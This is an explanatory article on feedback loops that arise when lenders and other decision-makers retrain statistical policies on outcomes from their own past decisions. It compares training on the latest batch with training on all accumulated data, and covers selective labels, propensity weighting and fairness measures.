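# Feedback loops in retrained decision policies: training on the latest batch or on all accumulated data

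## How a decision policy comes to be trained on its own past decisions

A decision policy is a rule that turns what an organisation knows about a case into a decision, or a probability of a favourable decision. Banks use such rules to grant loans, courts to release defendants before trial, employers to choose whom to hire and police forces to decide where to patrol. Many of these rules now rest on statistical models, which organisations refit from time to time on newer records. Those records come largely from the organisation's own earlier decisions. A bank learns about repayment from the loans it made, and an employer learns about job performance from the people it hired. A feedback loop arises when decisions under one version of a policy affect the data used to build a later version.

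Consumer lending is the standard example. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that outstanding consumer credit in the United States exceeded $5 trillion in 2023. Lenders approved much of it with the help of scorecards, which are models that estimate an applicant's risk of default. They build these scorecards from the repayment histories of people they have already accepted.

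### One lender, batch after batch

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, describe the lender's problem with four quantities. Each applicant has features x, such as salary, education and credit history, and belongs to a group z, such as men or women. The outcome y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if the applicant defaults. The decision d is 1 if the lender grants the loan and 0 if it refuses. A policy π gives the probability of acceptance for each combination of x and z. This probability, π(x, z), is called the propensity. Many real policies are deterministic. The lender estimates the probability of repayment and accepts everyone above a cut-off, so every propensity is either 0 or 1.

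The lender starts with an initial policy, perhaps a cautious cut-off on a credit score, and uses it to decide every application over a few months. It waits for the granted loans to run their course and stores x, z and y for each one. These records form a batch. The lender then fits a new policy and uses it for the next applicants, whose loans supply the next batch. Kilbertus and colleagues note that updating after every decision is usually impractical, so a model stays fixed between retrainings.

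In the simplest case, only the policy changes, and each batch of applications is a fresh draw from one fixed population with distribution P(x, z, y). Kozodoi and colleagues simulated such a lender for 500 rounds under the name "acceptance loop", generating every batch with the same parameters. The lender's repayment records grew each round but remained skewed towards the sort of applicant the scorecard accepts.

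### What the lender earns

The utility of a policy is the profit it would bring on average, per applicant, if the lender applied it to the whole population:

u(π) = E[d(y − c)]

Here c, a number between 0 and 1, is the cost of making a loan. With c = 0.7, a loan that the borrower repays earns 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, a default loses 0.7, and a refusal earns nothing. If an applicant repays with probability p, the expected profit from accepting them is 0.3p − 0.7(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.7. The lender breaks even on an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying, expects to earn 0.1 from one with an 80% chance, and expects to lose 0.2 on one with a 50% chance.

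If a lender knew every applicant's true probability of repayment and cared only about profit, it could simply accept everyone at or above 70% and refuse everyone else. Real lenders can only estimate that probability from past data, and the difficulty comes from the source of that data.

Utility describes one policy at one moment. It leaves out the money the lender lost while arriving at that policy, so Kilbertus and colleagues also measure effective utility. This is the sum of y − c over all the loans granted so far, divided by the number of people who have applied so far, including those refused. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people apply in each batch. Under the first policy the lender grants 40 loans, of which 30 are good and 10 default, for a profit of 9 − 7 = 2. Under the second it grants 50 loans, of which 42 are good and 8 default, for a profit of 12.6 − 5.6 = 7. The second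 policy has a utility of about 0.07 per applicant, but effective utility after two batches is 9/200, or 0.045, because it includes the weaker first batch. The two measures can rank retraining methods differently, since a method may lose a lot of money before it finds an excellent policy.

### Two measures of fairness

Profit alone does not show how a policy treats different groups. Two measures of this recur in the literature, and *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) formally defines both. Demographic parity requires the same acceptance rate in every group, while equality of opportunity requires this only among each group's qualified members, who in lending are the people who would repay. The table shows an invented policy applied to two groups of equal size.

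| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants who would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Applicants accepted | 50 | 50 |
| Accepted applicants who repay | 48 | 40 |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 50% |
| Acceptance rate among those who would repay | 60% | 80% |

The policy satisfies demographic parity, since half of each group gets a loan. It fails equality of opportunity because creditworthy members of group A have a 60% chance of acceptance, while those in group B have an 80% chance.

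Hardt and colleagues prefer equality of opportunity and raise two objections to demographic parity, both of which they trace to earlier work by Dwork and others. The first is that a lender could satisfy demographic parity while choosing well in one group and almost at random in the other. This may happen without any ill intent if the lender has little training data on one of the groups. The second objection concerns profit. If the lender in the table could foresee every outcome, it would accept the 80 good applicants in group A and the 50 in group B and earn 130 × 0.3 = 39. Equality of opportunity permits this because every creditworthy person gets a loan, but under demographic parity the lender could do no better than accept 50 good applicants from each group and earn 30.

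However, demographic parity has one practical advantage that matters a great deal for a lender that retrains on its own decisions. Anyone who can count applications and acceptances can check it. To check equality of opportunity, the lender needs the number of people who would repay (the second row of the table), which it does not have.

### Outcomes only for the accepted

A lender that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem selective labels in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), where "label" is the machine-learning term for a recorded outcome. In their main example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of all defendants. Similarly, in medicine, a diagnosis exists only for patients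 whom a doctor sent for a test. An untested patient either has the disease or doesn't, whereas a refused loan has no repayment to discover, but the data has the same gap in both cases.

Selective labels hinder evaluation as much as training. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, traces the core of the problem to evaluation data coming from the decision system that people hope to improve. In the lending set-up, a lender can calculate the utility of its current policy, since refusals count as zero and it sees how every granted loan turns out. But it cannot calculate the utility of a policy that would accept people the current one always refuses, because it never sees how loans to them would turn out.

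The missing outcomes also distort fairness measures. Suppose the lender in the table tries to check equality of opportunity with the outcomes it has. It knows of 48 people in group A and 40 in group B who repaid, and it accepted all of them. The acceptance rate is therefore 100% in both groups, as it would be under any policy, however unfair. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves the general result that equality of opportunity computed only on accepted people always shows a gap of zero.

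Kilbertus and colleagues express the skew in the data with a formula. If a lender runs policy π, the complete records it collects follow the distribution

P_π(x, z, y) ∝ P(y | x, z) · π(x, z) · P(x, z)

They call this the distribution induced by π. The first factor is the probability of each outcome for a given kind of applicant, the second is the propensity, and the third is how common that kind of applicant is. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the overall acceptance rate makes the probabilities add up to 1.

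In a hypothetical example of the formula, 40% of applicants have low scores and repay 40% of the time, 30% have middling scores and repay 75% of the time, and 30% have high scores and repay 90% of the time. The lender refuses everyone with a low score, accepts half of those with middling scores and accepts everyone with a high score, so it grants loans to 0 + 15 + 30 = 45% of applicants. In its records, a third of borrowers have middling scores and two thirds have high scores. Their repayment rate is 85%, but the rate would be 65.5% if every applicant received a loan.

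The lender has too few borrowers with middling scores on file, but the ones it has are typical of that group and repay 75% of the time, as the formula implies. The lender can correct for their scarcity by giving each of them more weight. It can't do this for low scorers, because their propensity is 0, which makes the product 0 and leaves no records to reweight.

All this assumes that the propensity depends only on x and z, which is often false in lending. Kozodoi and colleagues mention applicants whom the scorecard would have accepted but staff reject by hand because of a court judgment over debt. If the judgment is missing from the stored features, borrowers with a given x are no longer typical of applicants with that x, and the first factor in the formula is wrong as well.

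The size of the skew is hard to measure because doing so requires lending to people the lender would normally turn away. Kozodoi and colleagues had such data from Monedo, a firm that made small loans in Spain. Of the 39,579 applicants Monedo had accepted in the ordinary way, 39% were bad risks, meaning that they fell at least three months behind. In a separate sample of 1,967 applications approved at random, 66% were bad risks. Micro-lending is risky, and other lenders may see a smaller difference. Still, a model trained on Monedo's ordinary customers would have been fitted to a much safer group than the people applying for loans.

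### Three ways for a decision to reach the next policy

So far, the policy has only selected which outcomes the lender sees. It has not changed the applicants, and each stored record has been accurate. Its decisions can also affect the lender's training data in two other ways.

In one feedback loop, the policy changes the people it scores. Applicants who know or guess the rule may open extra credit lines to raise their scores, or they may put their finances in order. The loan itself can also help or hurt them, and the delayed impact of such decisions on a group may outlast any single policy. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes a cycle that combines these changes with selection. The lender publishes a model, and the population reacts to it, which changes the distribution of features x and outcomes y. The lender then observes the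 features, scores the applicants, and sees the outcomes of only those above the cut-off. If applicants game the score, they change x but not y, so a given score comes to mean something different, whereas a real improvement in their finances changes x and, through it, y, so the score can keep its meaning.

A decision can also change the data recorded about a case. A lender may charge a borrower it considers risky a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Policing is the best-known example. Officers record crime where they patrol, so a neighbourhood without patrols may appear to have little crime. This is a worse problem than the missing outcome of a refused loan, because unobserved crime appears in the data as a zero rather than a visible blank, and the zero looks like a real observation.

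If a lender accepted every applicant for a year, it would see every outcome and selection would stop, but the other two mechanisms would continue. People would still react to whatever they believed the rule to be, and high interest rates would still cause defaults.

Other authors divide the ground more finely. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, distinguish five loops according to the part of the process that a decision affects, and they checked the scheme against 27 papers:

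- In a sampling loop, decisions affect who enters the process at all, as when members of a group with low acceptance rates stop applying.
- In an individual loop, a decision changes the person's real characteristics, such as the ability to repay.
- In a feature loop, a decision changes the observable stand-in for those characteristics, such as the credit score.
- In an ML model loop, a decision determines which cases join the data for training or testing the next model.
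- In an outcome loop, a decision changes the outcome before anyone observes it, as the higher interest rate does.

Selective labels are the clearest example of an ML model loop. Changes in people include the individual loop and most of the feature and sampling loops. A lower credit score, for example, counts as a change in the person because it follows them to the next lender, even if they are as reliable as before. The outcome loop belongs with changes to the record. Pagan and colleagues classify predictive policing as an ML model loop because police data contain only the crimes registered in patrolled areas, but it also belongs with changes to the record because the missing crimes lower a neighbourhood's count. Several loops can operate at once, and all five may do so in lending.

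According to their work, retraining alone does not create an ML model loop. A lender that somehow obtained every applicant's outcome, regardless of its decision, could refit its model every month without creating one. *Closing the Loop* (2023), a shorter version of the work, concludes that feedback can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce bias.

### Which past data to use

A lender about to retrain for the fifth time has five batches of data. It gathered each under a different policy, so each has its own induced distribution, with many examples in some regions and none in others. If applicants have been reacting to the policies, the batches also come from somewhat different populations. The lender has to decide which batches to use to train the next policy. Kilbertus and colleagues name two options: the iterative sequence, which uses only the latest batch, and the aggregated sequence, which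 uses every batch so far.

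## Two ways to use past data: the latest batch or every batch so far

Call the lender's initial policy π₀ and the batch of loans made under it D₀, the next policy π₁ and its batch D₁, and so on. Kilbertus and colleagues treat each refit as an update rule A, a procedure that takes the current policy and a set of records and returns the next policy. Their two sequences differ only in the records that go into the rule:

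Iterative sequence: πₜ₊₁ = A(πₜ, Dₜ)

Aggregated sequence: πₜ₊₁ = A(πₜ, D₀ ∪ D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₜ)

At the fifth retraining, the lender fits π₅ to D₄ alone under the latest-batch rule and to all of D₀ to D₄ under the all-data rule. If the batches hold similar numbers of loans, the newest batch makes up a fifth of the accumulated data at the fifth retraining and a twentieth at the twentieth. The policy therefore tends to change less with each retraining under the all-data rule, but under the latest-batch rule it can change as much at the twentieth retraining as at the second.

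Both rules produce the same π₁ because only one batch exists at that point. From π₂ onwards the policies can differ, and lenders with different policies accept different people and collect different records. A fair comparison has to run each sequence separately from the start, because fitting two models to one stored archive would miss the effect of each policy on the records collected.

Kilbertus and colleagues give two reasons for a lender to learn in steps rather than from one very large batch collected under π₀. First, if π₀ is a poor policy, collecting a large batch costs a lot of money. Second, if π₀ rarely accepts a kind of applicant whom a better policy would often accept, the estimates for those applicants come from few records and are very noisy.

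Software engineers call these two options "sliding window" and "full-history" retraining, and financial forecasters call them "rolling" and "recursive" windows. According to *Predicting Credit Spreads and Ratings with Machine Learning* (2025), which applies both to bonds, the rolling window follows relationships that vary over time, while the recursive window uses the long memory of financial series.

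### Windows and decaying weights

Many practical schemes fall between the two rules. A sliding window keeps only the last W batches, so W = 1 is the latest-batch rule and a window as long as the whole history is the all-data rule. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), for example, the model that scores loans issued in 2015 trains on loans issued from 2012 to 2014.

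A lender can also keep every batch but give older ones less weight. With a decay factor θ between 0 and 1, the latest batch has weight 1, the one before it θ, the one before that θ², and so on. The table shows how four schemes divide the total weight among five batches of equal size.

| Scheme | D₀ | D₁ | D₂ | D₃ | D₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest batch | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Window of three | 0% | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
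| Decay with θ = 0.5 | 3% | 6% | 13% | 26% | 52% |
| All data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Some methods choose the window length based on the data. ADWIN, for example, compares the older and newer parts of a window and signals a change when their averages differ by more than chance would explain. Other methods use several windows instead of one. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) describes a scheme that trains a separate model on each block of data, keeps a fixed number of models, and replaces whichever does worst on the newest block. *Comparing training window selection methods for prediction in non‐stationary time series* found in simulations that using several windows generally beat using one. The advantage was smaller on real data, and elaborate ways of combining the windows did little better than a plain average.

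### Memory in the starting point

The update rule A takes both the old policy and the data as inputs. Many models learn by gradient descent, which improves a starting set of parameters in small steps. A warm start uses the previous model's parameters as the starting point, while retraining from scratch uses fresh values. The algorithm that Kilbertus and colleagues use for their exploring policies makes a warm start at every update, so even in their iterative sequence, πₜ₊₁ depends on Dₜ directly and on every earlier batch through πₜ.

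A hypothetical lender shows how strong this memory can be. For a band of credit scores, it stores only the estimated repayment rate, and each update moves that estimate halfway towards the rate in the newest batch. If the old estimate is 70% and borrowers in the newest batch repay 80% of the time, the new estimate is 75%. The newest batch has a weight of one half, the batch before it a quarter and the one before that an eighth. Although this lender trains only on its latest batch, its estimate is almost the same as under the decay scheme in the table.

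The starting parameters have less influence on the result the longer training runs. A logistic regression with a standard penalty on large parameters has a single best fit to any dataset, and training that runs to completion reaches it from any starting point. *Performative Prediction* (2020) therefore analyses retraining that finds the exact best fit to the data from the last model separately from retraining that takes a single gradient step from the old parameters.

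A model can retain some information from earlier batches even after it is fully trained on the latest one. Suppose it has a separate parameter for each score band, and the latest batch contains no borrowers from the lowest band. Training then leaves that band's parameter unchanged, so a lender that uses a warm start keeps its old estimate, while a lender that retrains from scratch is left with an arbitrary initial value. The lender with the warm start still has some knowledge of people it has stopped accepting, but no way to update it.

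A neural network's performance can also depend on whether it is retrained from scratch or from its earlier parameters. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) compared a network trained from scratch on a full dataset with one trained first on half the data and then, from those parameters, on all of it. Both fitted the training data equally well, but the warm-started network did worse on new examples. This problem seems avoidable, since *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) nearly closed the gap by restarting the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps.

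In that experiment, the warm-started network's second round of training still included all the old data. A network trained only on the new data also tends to forget what it learned before. Shen, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Step Out and Seek Around*, studied warm starts in image classification with data that arrived in stages. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) calculated from their tables that, by the tenth stage, a warm-started network that reused none of the earlier data was about 17 percentage points behind a network retrained from scratch on all the accumulated data. The gap was negligible when the warm-started network reused all the earlier data.

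Still, small and frequent updates can matter more than the schedule of full refits. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) simulated a linear classifier on artificial data, network traffic and LendingClub loans, refitting it from scratch on a buffer of recent records. When the classifier also updated slightly after every new case, none of 54 comparisons between schedules, including never refitting, showed a practically important difference. If it did not change between refits, the choice of schedule changed accuracy after a shift in the data by 15 to 55 percentage points. However, the classifier received every true outcome immediately, whereas a lender waits months or years to learn whether a borrower repays.

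### What pooled records represent

If every batch comes from N fresh applicants out of the same population, the distribution of the pooled records has a simple form. (In what follows, x includes the group z.) On average, the batch gathered under policy πᵢ contains N · P(x) · πᵢ(x) loans to applicants with features x. Adding up the batches from π₀ to πₜ gives

N · P(x) · [π₀(x) + π₁(x) + … + πₜ(x)] = (t + 1) · N · P(x) · π̄(x)

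where π̄(x) is the average propensity of all the past policies. The pooled records therefore look like the records of one policy that accepts people with probability π̄(x). To make them represent all applicants, the lender should give each record a weight of 1/π̄(x). If the batches differ in size, each policy counts towards the average in proportion to the number of people who applied under it, including those it refused.

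In an invented example, a lender receives 1,000 applications per batch. Half come from a lower score band, where 60% of borrowers repay, and half from an upper band, where 90% repay. The lender's first policy accepts 80% of the lower band, and its second, adopted after some losses, accepts only 20%. Both accept everyone in the upper band. After one batch under each policy, the pooled data contain 500 loans to the lower band (400 + 100) and 1,000 to the upper band, although 1,000 people from each band applied.

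The lender now wants to know what it would earn if it stopped using the score and accepted everyone. With a cost of c = 0.7, the 500 lower-band loans lost 50 in total and the 1,000 upper-band loans earned 200.

| Weight on each lower-band loan | Lower-band applicants represented | Estimated profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| None (each loan counts once) | 500 | 0.075 |
| 1/0.5, from the average propensity | 1,000 | 0.05 |
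| 1/0.2, from the latest propensity | 2,500 | −0.025 |

With the average propensity, the lender correctly estimates a profit of 0.05 per applicant. With the latest propensity, the lender treats the 400 loans from the first batch as if they had been approved under the strict second policy, which rarely approves such applicants. It therefore counts each of these loans five times and wrongly predicts a loss.

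This mistake does not change the repayment rates within each band, which are 60% and 90% under any of these weights, so a model that can fit each band separately would be unaffected. The weights matter when a lender estimates something about the whole population, such as utility or a group's acceptance rate, or when a model is too simple to fit different kinds of applicant separately.

The basic form of Kilbertus and colleagues' algorithm divides by the propensity of the policy just before the new one. This is correct for the iterative sequence, but with pooled records it would cause the error in the last row of the table. They note that the algorithm also works with several past policies if the lender makes a separate estimate from each policy's data, using that policy's own propensity, and averages the estimates.

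That method is also correct on average, but it wastes information. In the example, each lower-band loan from the first batch would have a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each one from the second batch would have a weight of 5. The second batch's 100 loans would count for as much as the first batch's 400. With these weights, an estimate of the lower band's repayment rate is only as precise as one from 320 equally weighted loans, even though the lender has 500.

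Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2017) proved the general result in *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers*. They studied systems such as ad placement, where a company wants to estimate the value of a new policy from the logs of several old ones. Weighting by the average propensity gives an unbiased estimate, and its variance is never higher than when each record is weighted by its own policy's propensity. It also requires only one of the old policies, rather than all of them, to have had some chance of approving each kind of applicant. If the second policy in the example had refused the whole lower band, its propensity there would be 0 and its batch would contain no lower-band loans. Weighted by the first policy's own propensity, the first batch's 400 loans would count 1.25 times each and represent only 500 of the 1,000 lower-band applicants. The average propensity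 would be 0.4, and 400/0.4 gives the correct 1,000.

*Off-policy Learning for Multiple Loggers* (2019) extends the average-propensity weight from evaluating a given policy to learning a new one. Both uses require the lender to know how likely each past policy was to accept each borrower on file, including borrowers who applied under a different policy. Agarwal and colleagues consider this a mild requirement because a company can keep the code of its old policies. It is harder to meet if loan officers overruled the code.

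Even correctly weighted old data can make an estimate worse. Agarwal and colleagues give a small example with two kinds of user and two possible actions, where the right action gives a reward of 10 and the wrong one a reward of 1. The new policy picks the right action 80% of the time. One old policy did so 90% of the time and the other 20% of the time, and the analyst has one record from each. Using each record with the propensity of the policy that produced it gives an estimate with a variance of 64.27. Using the average of the two policies' propensities instead reduces the variance to 12.43, but discarding the record from the less similar policy reduces it to 4.27. Keeping both records and giving 98% of the weight to the one from the more similar policy reduces it slightly further, to 4.19.

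The discarded record in this example does harm only because it comes from a policy very unlike the new one; nothing in the example has gone out of date. An old batch gathered under a policy similar to the new one could be more useful than a recent batch gathered under a different policy. The latest-batch rule benefits from this effect if successive policies are similar, as they often are once a sequence has settled.

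Agarwal and colleagues tested both kinds of weighting on three datasets. Weighting whole batches by their similarity to the new policy worked better when the old policies differed greatly, and using the average propensity worked better when they were similar. *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (Huh and Seo, 2026) derives weights that combine the two ideas. They start from the average propensity and add a correction based on how much the old policies overlap, which reduces the estimate's variance while keeping it unbiased. In the paper's experiments, this method generally improved on the earlier schemes.

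### When old batches help and when they mislead

Pooling gives a lender more records and often more kinds of applicant. Suppose a lender's successive credit score cut-offs were 650, 620 and 680. Its latest batch has no borrowers below 680, while the pooled data include borrowers down to 620. Only the second batch has borrowers between 620 and 650, so the average propensity there is one third and each of those loans gets a weight of 3. Pooling adds nothing below 620, where every past policy refused applicants and the average propensity is 0.

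The drawback is that old records may describe a relationship that no longer holds. Imagine a score band in which 80% of borrowers repaid during the first four batches and only 75% repay now. An estimate from the latest batch is right on average but noisy, while an estimate from all five batches is steadier but centres on 79%. Which one is better depends on the size of the batches:

- With 50 borrowers from the band in each batch, the typical error (the root mean square error) is about 6.1 percentage points for the latest batch and 4.8 for the pooled data.
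- With 100 borrowers in each batch, the two are almost equal, at 4.3 and 4.4 points.
- With 1,000 borrowers in each batch, the error is 1.4 points for the latest batch and 4.0 for the pooled data.

More data per batch reduces the noise in both estimates but doesn't correct for the outdated 80%. A large lender therefore has more reason than a small one to discard old batches. Similarly, any lender has more reason to discard a large group's old records than a small group's.

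Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, express this trade in a formula. A lender gives weight βₖ to the batch from k periods ago, with the weights adding up to 1. Under their assumptions, the expected extra error in the next period, compared with the best possible model, is proportional to

E[(W_next − Σ βₖWₖ)²] + Σ βₖ²rₖ

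Here W measures how much more or less common a given kind of record is in one period than in an underlying average distribution. The first term is the mismatch between the next period and the weighted mix of past ones. The second is sampling noise, and rₖ is larger when batch k is smaller. With five equal batches, pooling reduces the noise term to a fifth of its value with the latest batch alone.

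The familiar schemes are special cases. If noise dominates, pooling all the data is best. If mismatch dominates, the best weights depend on how the shifts develop over time. When each period's shift partly carries over to the next, the best weights put a share φ, the strength of the carry-over, on the latest batch and spread the rest evenly over the whole history. If instead some of each shock is temporary, the best weights decay exponentially.

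Jeong and colleagues assume that the shifts are the sum of many small, unpredictable changes. A shift that a lender causes by moving its cut-off is neither small nor unpredictable, so the formula can help such a lender understand the trade-off but not decide how to weight its batches.

Covariate shift and concept drift are two kinds of change in the population that need different treatment. In covariate shift, the mix of applicants P(x) changes while the relation between features and outcome, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, a bank that advertises to students may receive more applications from people with short credit histories. In concept drift, P(y | x) changes, as when people with a given score repay less often during a recession than they did before.

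Under covariate shift, old records remain accurate and the lender only needs to reweight them. If batch i came from a population Pᵢ(x), the pooled records follow the average of πᵢ(x) · Pᵢ(x), so the right weight is the current P(x) divided by that average. Under concept drift, the old outcomes are out of date, and no weight that depends on x alone can correct for that. The lender has to give the old records less weight or drop them.

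The two changes are easy to confuse in practice. When Dasari screened a set of 590,000 card transactions for the simulations, 190 of the 428 features had shifted significantly between the first and second halves. Yet models trained on the earlier data showed no consistent loss of accuracy on the later data. A lender that dropped old batches whenever its applicants changed would have thrown away useful data here.

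A lender knows the features of everyone who applies, so it can see a change in its applicants immediately. But it can detect concept drift only from outcomes, which arrive late and only for the people it accepts. If low scorers become more likely to repay while the lender is refusing them, it won't be able to see that change in its data.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) reports that using earlier batches can help retraining converge, even when applicants react to each policy.

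### Comparisons on ordinary data streams

Most direct comparisons of windowed and cumulative retraining come from fields where the model's decisions do not affect the data. In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) compared the two on records of hard-disk failures from Backblaze and of failed computing jobs from Alibaba and Google. They trained an initial model on the first half of each dataset and then retrained it every month, week or day, depending on the dataset. The cumulative version kept all earlier data as it added more, while the windowed version dropped the oldest period whenever it added a new one, so its training set stayed about the same size.

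Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-failure. The window and the full history did equally well on the Backblaze data. The window was about 1% better on the Alibaba data, and the full history was at most 1.5% better on the Google data. The Google records cover only 29 days, and they suggest that the model may still have had too few examples. When models were retrained on a fixed schedule, the window used almost 25% less energy than the full history, which is their main reason for recommending it.

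The age of data has larger effects in text. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate small language model on each year of web text in three collections, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. They tested every model on every year in its collection. Errors grew steadily with the gap between training and test years, and they grew faster when the test text was later than the training text than when it was earlier. They also compared ways to predict a model's score on next year's data, using 19 models and 12 datasets. Predicting with last year's score alone gave an average error about a third lower than predicting with the mean of all earlier years. With monthly data the reduction was about a fifth.

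None of these studies includes feedback from decisions, so they cannot show which rule a lender should use. A hard disk fails or survives whatever the model predicts, and the operator learns the outcome either way. In Dasari's loan simulations, the historical loans also arrived in the same order whatever the simulated model predicted. Dropping an old batch from such data reduces the sample size somewhat, but the next batch will contain much the same range of cases. A lender that drops an old batch, however, may lose its only records of people it no longer accepts, and its next batch will not replace them.

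## Why neither way finds good applicants whom the policy always rejects

If every policy so far has rejected a certain kind of applicant, no batch contains any of them, so the lender knows equally little about them under either retraining rule. Kilbertus and colleagues address this situation for policies with a fixed cut-off in Propositions 1 and 2 and Corollary 3. How far these results apply to a real lender depends on their premises.

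### Equal profits on the records

Proposition 1 covers a single retraining. A lender collects repayment records under a deterministic policy π₀ and then searches for the policy that would earn the most on these records. Suppose π₀ refuses a group V that makes up a positive share of all applicants and would repay at a rate of at least c. Then at least one of the policies that earn the most on these records earns less in the whole population than the optimal policy π*.

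The paper's premise is worded slightly differently. The repayment rate in V must be at least c in the population but below c in the records, although a group with no loans has no recorded rate. The proof uses this condition only to conclude that π₀ refuses everyone in V.

The result arises because policies that differ only on applicants who were always rejected earn the same on the records. In an invented example with c = 0.7, 30% of applicants are in an upper score band, where 90% repay, and 30% are in a middle band, where 75% repay. The rest are bad risks. The starting policy accepts only the upper band. On the resulting records, a policy that accepts only the upper band and one that accepts both bands each earn 0.2 per loan, because the records contain no middle-band loans. In the whole population, however, accepting only the upper band earns 0.06 per applicant, while accepting both earns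 0.075.

Proposition 1 shows that the worse policy can be among those that look best, not that the lender must choose it. The lender might still choose the better policy through luck or a sensible guess, but its repayment data wouldn't help it decide.

### Many retrainings with a fixed cut-off

Proposition 2 follows a whole sequence of policies, all of which use a fixed cut-off. The first is stricter than π*, meaning that it refuses everyone π* would refuse and some other people as well. Each update is also "non-exploring": the new policy accepts nobody whom the old one refused. (The paper's formula for this has the two sets of refused applicants the wrong way round, but its definition in words is the one the argument needs.) An update may break this last condition at retraining t with a probability of at most δₜ. The probability that the lender has still not reached π* after T retrainings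 is then greater than

1 − (δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δ_T)

To reach π*, the lender must at some point accept people it used to refuse. The chance of this happening at any one retraining is at most δₜ, so the chance of it ever happening is at most the sum of the δₜ. If δₜ is 1% each time, the chance that the lender is still wrong after ten retrainings is roughly 90% or more. After a hundred, the sum reaches 1 and the formula gives no guarantee.

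Many lenders use a fixed cut-off. At some of them, staff occasionally approve applicants below it, and these loans provide a few of the outcomes that would otherwise be missing. But those applicants may not be typical of others with the same score, since staff chose them by hand.

The argument assumes a strict starting policy, but it doesn't need to. If the policy is too lenient towards some applicants and too strict towards others, the argument still applies to the people it wrongly refuses. The argument fails only if the starting policy already accepts everyone worth accepting, because the lender then has outcomes for all of them and only needs to learn whom to stop accepting.

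The result follows mostly from the non-exploring condition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. A lender that never accepts anyone it used to refuse can't discover that some of them were good applicants. The practical question is which learning methods meet this condition.

The formal statement uses data from the latest policy only, but the argument extends to pooled data. Suppose that no update accepts anyone refused by every policy that supplied its data. Under the latest-batch rule, that data comes from one policy, so the set of accepted applicants can only shrink. Under the all-data rule, the set can shrink and grow back, but never beyond the people π₀ accepted. Under either rule, the lender therefore keeps rejecting any good applicants whom π₀ refused.

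Kilbertus and colleagues call a learning method "error based" if it changes its decisions only when they are wrong on the training data. Their example is gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. Error-based methods can meet the non-exploring condition. According to Corollary 3, a deterministic policy that makes no errors but differs from π* will never converge to π* under an error-based method.

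As written, the corollary requires the policy to make no errors in the whole population. It would then cover almost nothing, since a policy that accepts exactly the people who would repay is already the most profitable one. The proof requires only that the policy make no errors on the collected data. Everyone in those data received a loan, so this means no borrower in the batch defaulted.

Batches without defaults are rare in lending. If 90% of borrowers repay, about one in 38,000 batches of 100 loans is free of defaults. Even if 99% repay, only 37% are, and with 1,000 loans per batch, almost none are. Kilbertus and colleagues conclude that learning within deterministic policies "is guaranteed to fail" with error-based methods, but they prove this only for as long as nobody defaults.

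### Extrapolating below the cut-off

An obvious objection to these results is that a fitted curve predicts a repayment rate for every score, including scores the lender has never accepted. Suppose that 90% of borrowers with scores of 700 to 749 repay, and 82% of those with scores of 650 to 699. A straight line through these rates predicts 74% for scores of 600 to 649 and 66% for scores of 550 to 599. A lender that breaks even at 70% would therefore start accepting scores of 600 to 649, although it has never lent to anyone in that band. The new loans would add another point to the line, and the lender might extend its lending down several bands this way.

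This breaks the non-exploring condition, and decision trees can break it even more easily. A tree fitted to scores above 650 gives an applicant with a score of 500 the same prediction as one just above 650, because it has no data to separate them. If borrowers just above 650 repay 80% of the time, a lender that relied on the tree's predictions would accept everyone.

However, the lender can correct its predictions only for bands it lends to. If the band from 600 to 649 really repays at 60%, the lender loses 0.1 per loan for one batch, sees the defaults and stops lending to that band. If the band below it really repays at 72%, the lender still rejects it because it predicts 66%, and so never sees the repayments that would show the prediction is too low. Extrapolation therefore helps the lender only until it reaches a profitable group that it predicts to be unprofitable.

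Kilbertus and colleagues tested extrapolation in a simulation based on FICO credit scores, using the data described by Hardt and colleagues. A hypothetical new bank sees scores from 300 to 820 but doesn't know how repayment depends on them. Its applicants are 80% white and 20% black. The bank begins by accepting everyone above a starting cut-off, which the researchers varied from 500 to 800. For each cut-off, they sampled 10,000 scores, enough that a shortage of data wouldn't explain any failure. They fitted a logistic regression to the repayment records, accepted anyone whose predicted repayment rate was above c = 0.7, and measured the resulting policy on a million simulated applicants.

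When the starting cut-off was 650 or higher, the learned policies were essentially useless. Lower starting cut-offs could lead to almost optimal policies, with a smaller gap in acceptance rates between the two groups than under the most profitable policy. The higher cut-offs also led to demographic parity, but this means little when a policy is useless, because a policy that refuses everyone or accepts everyone satisfies demographic parity automatically.

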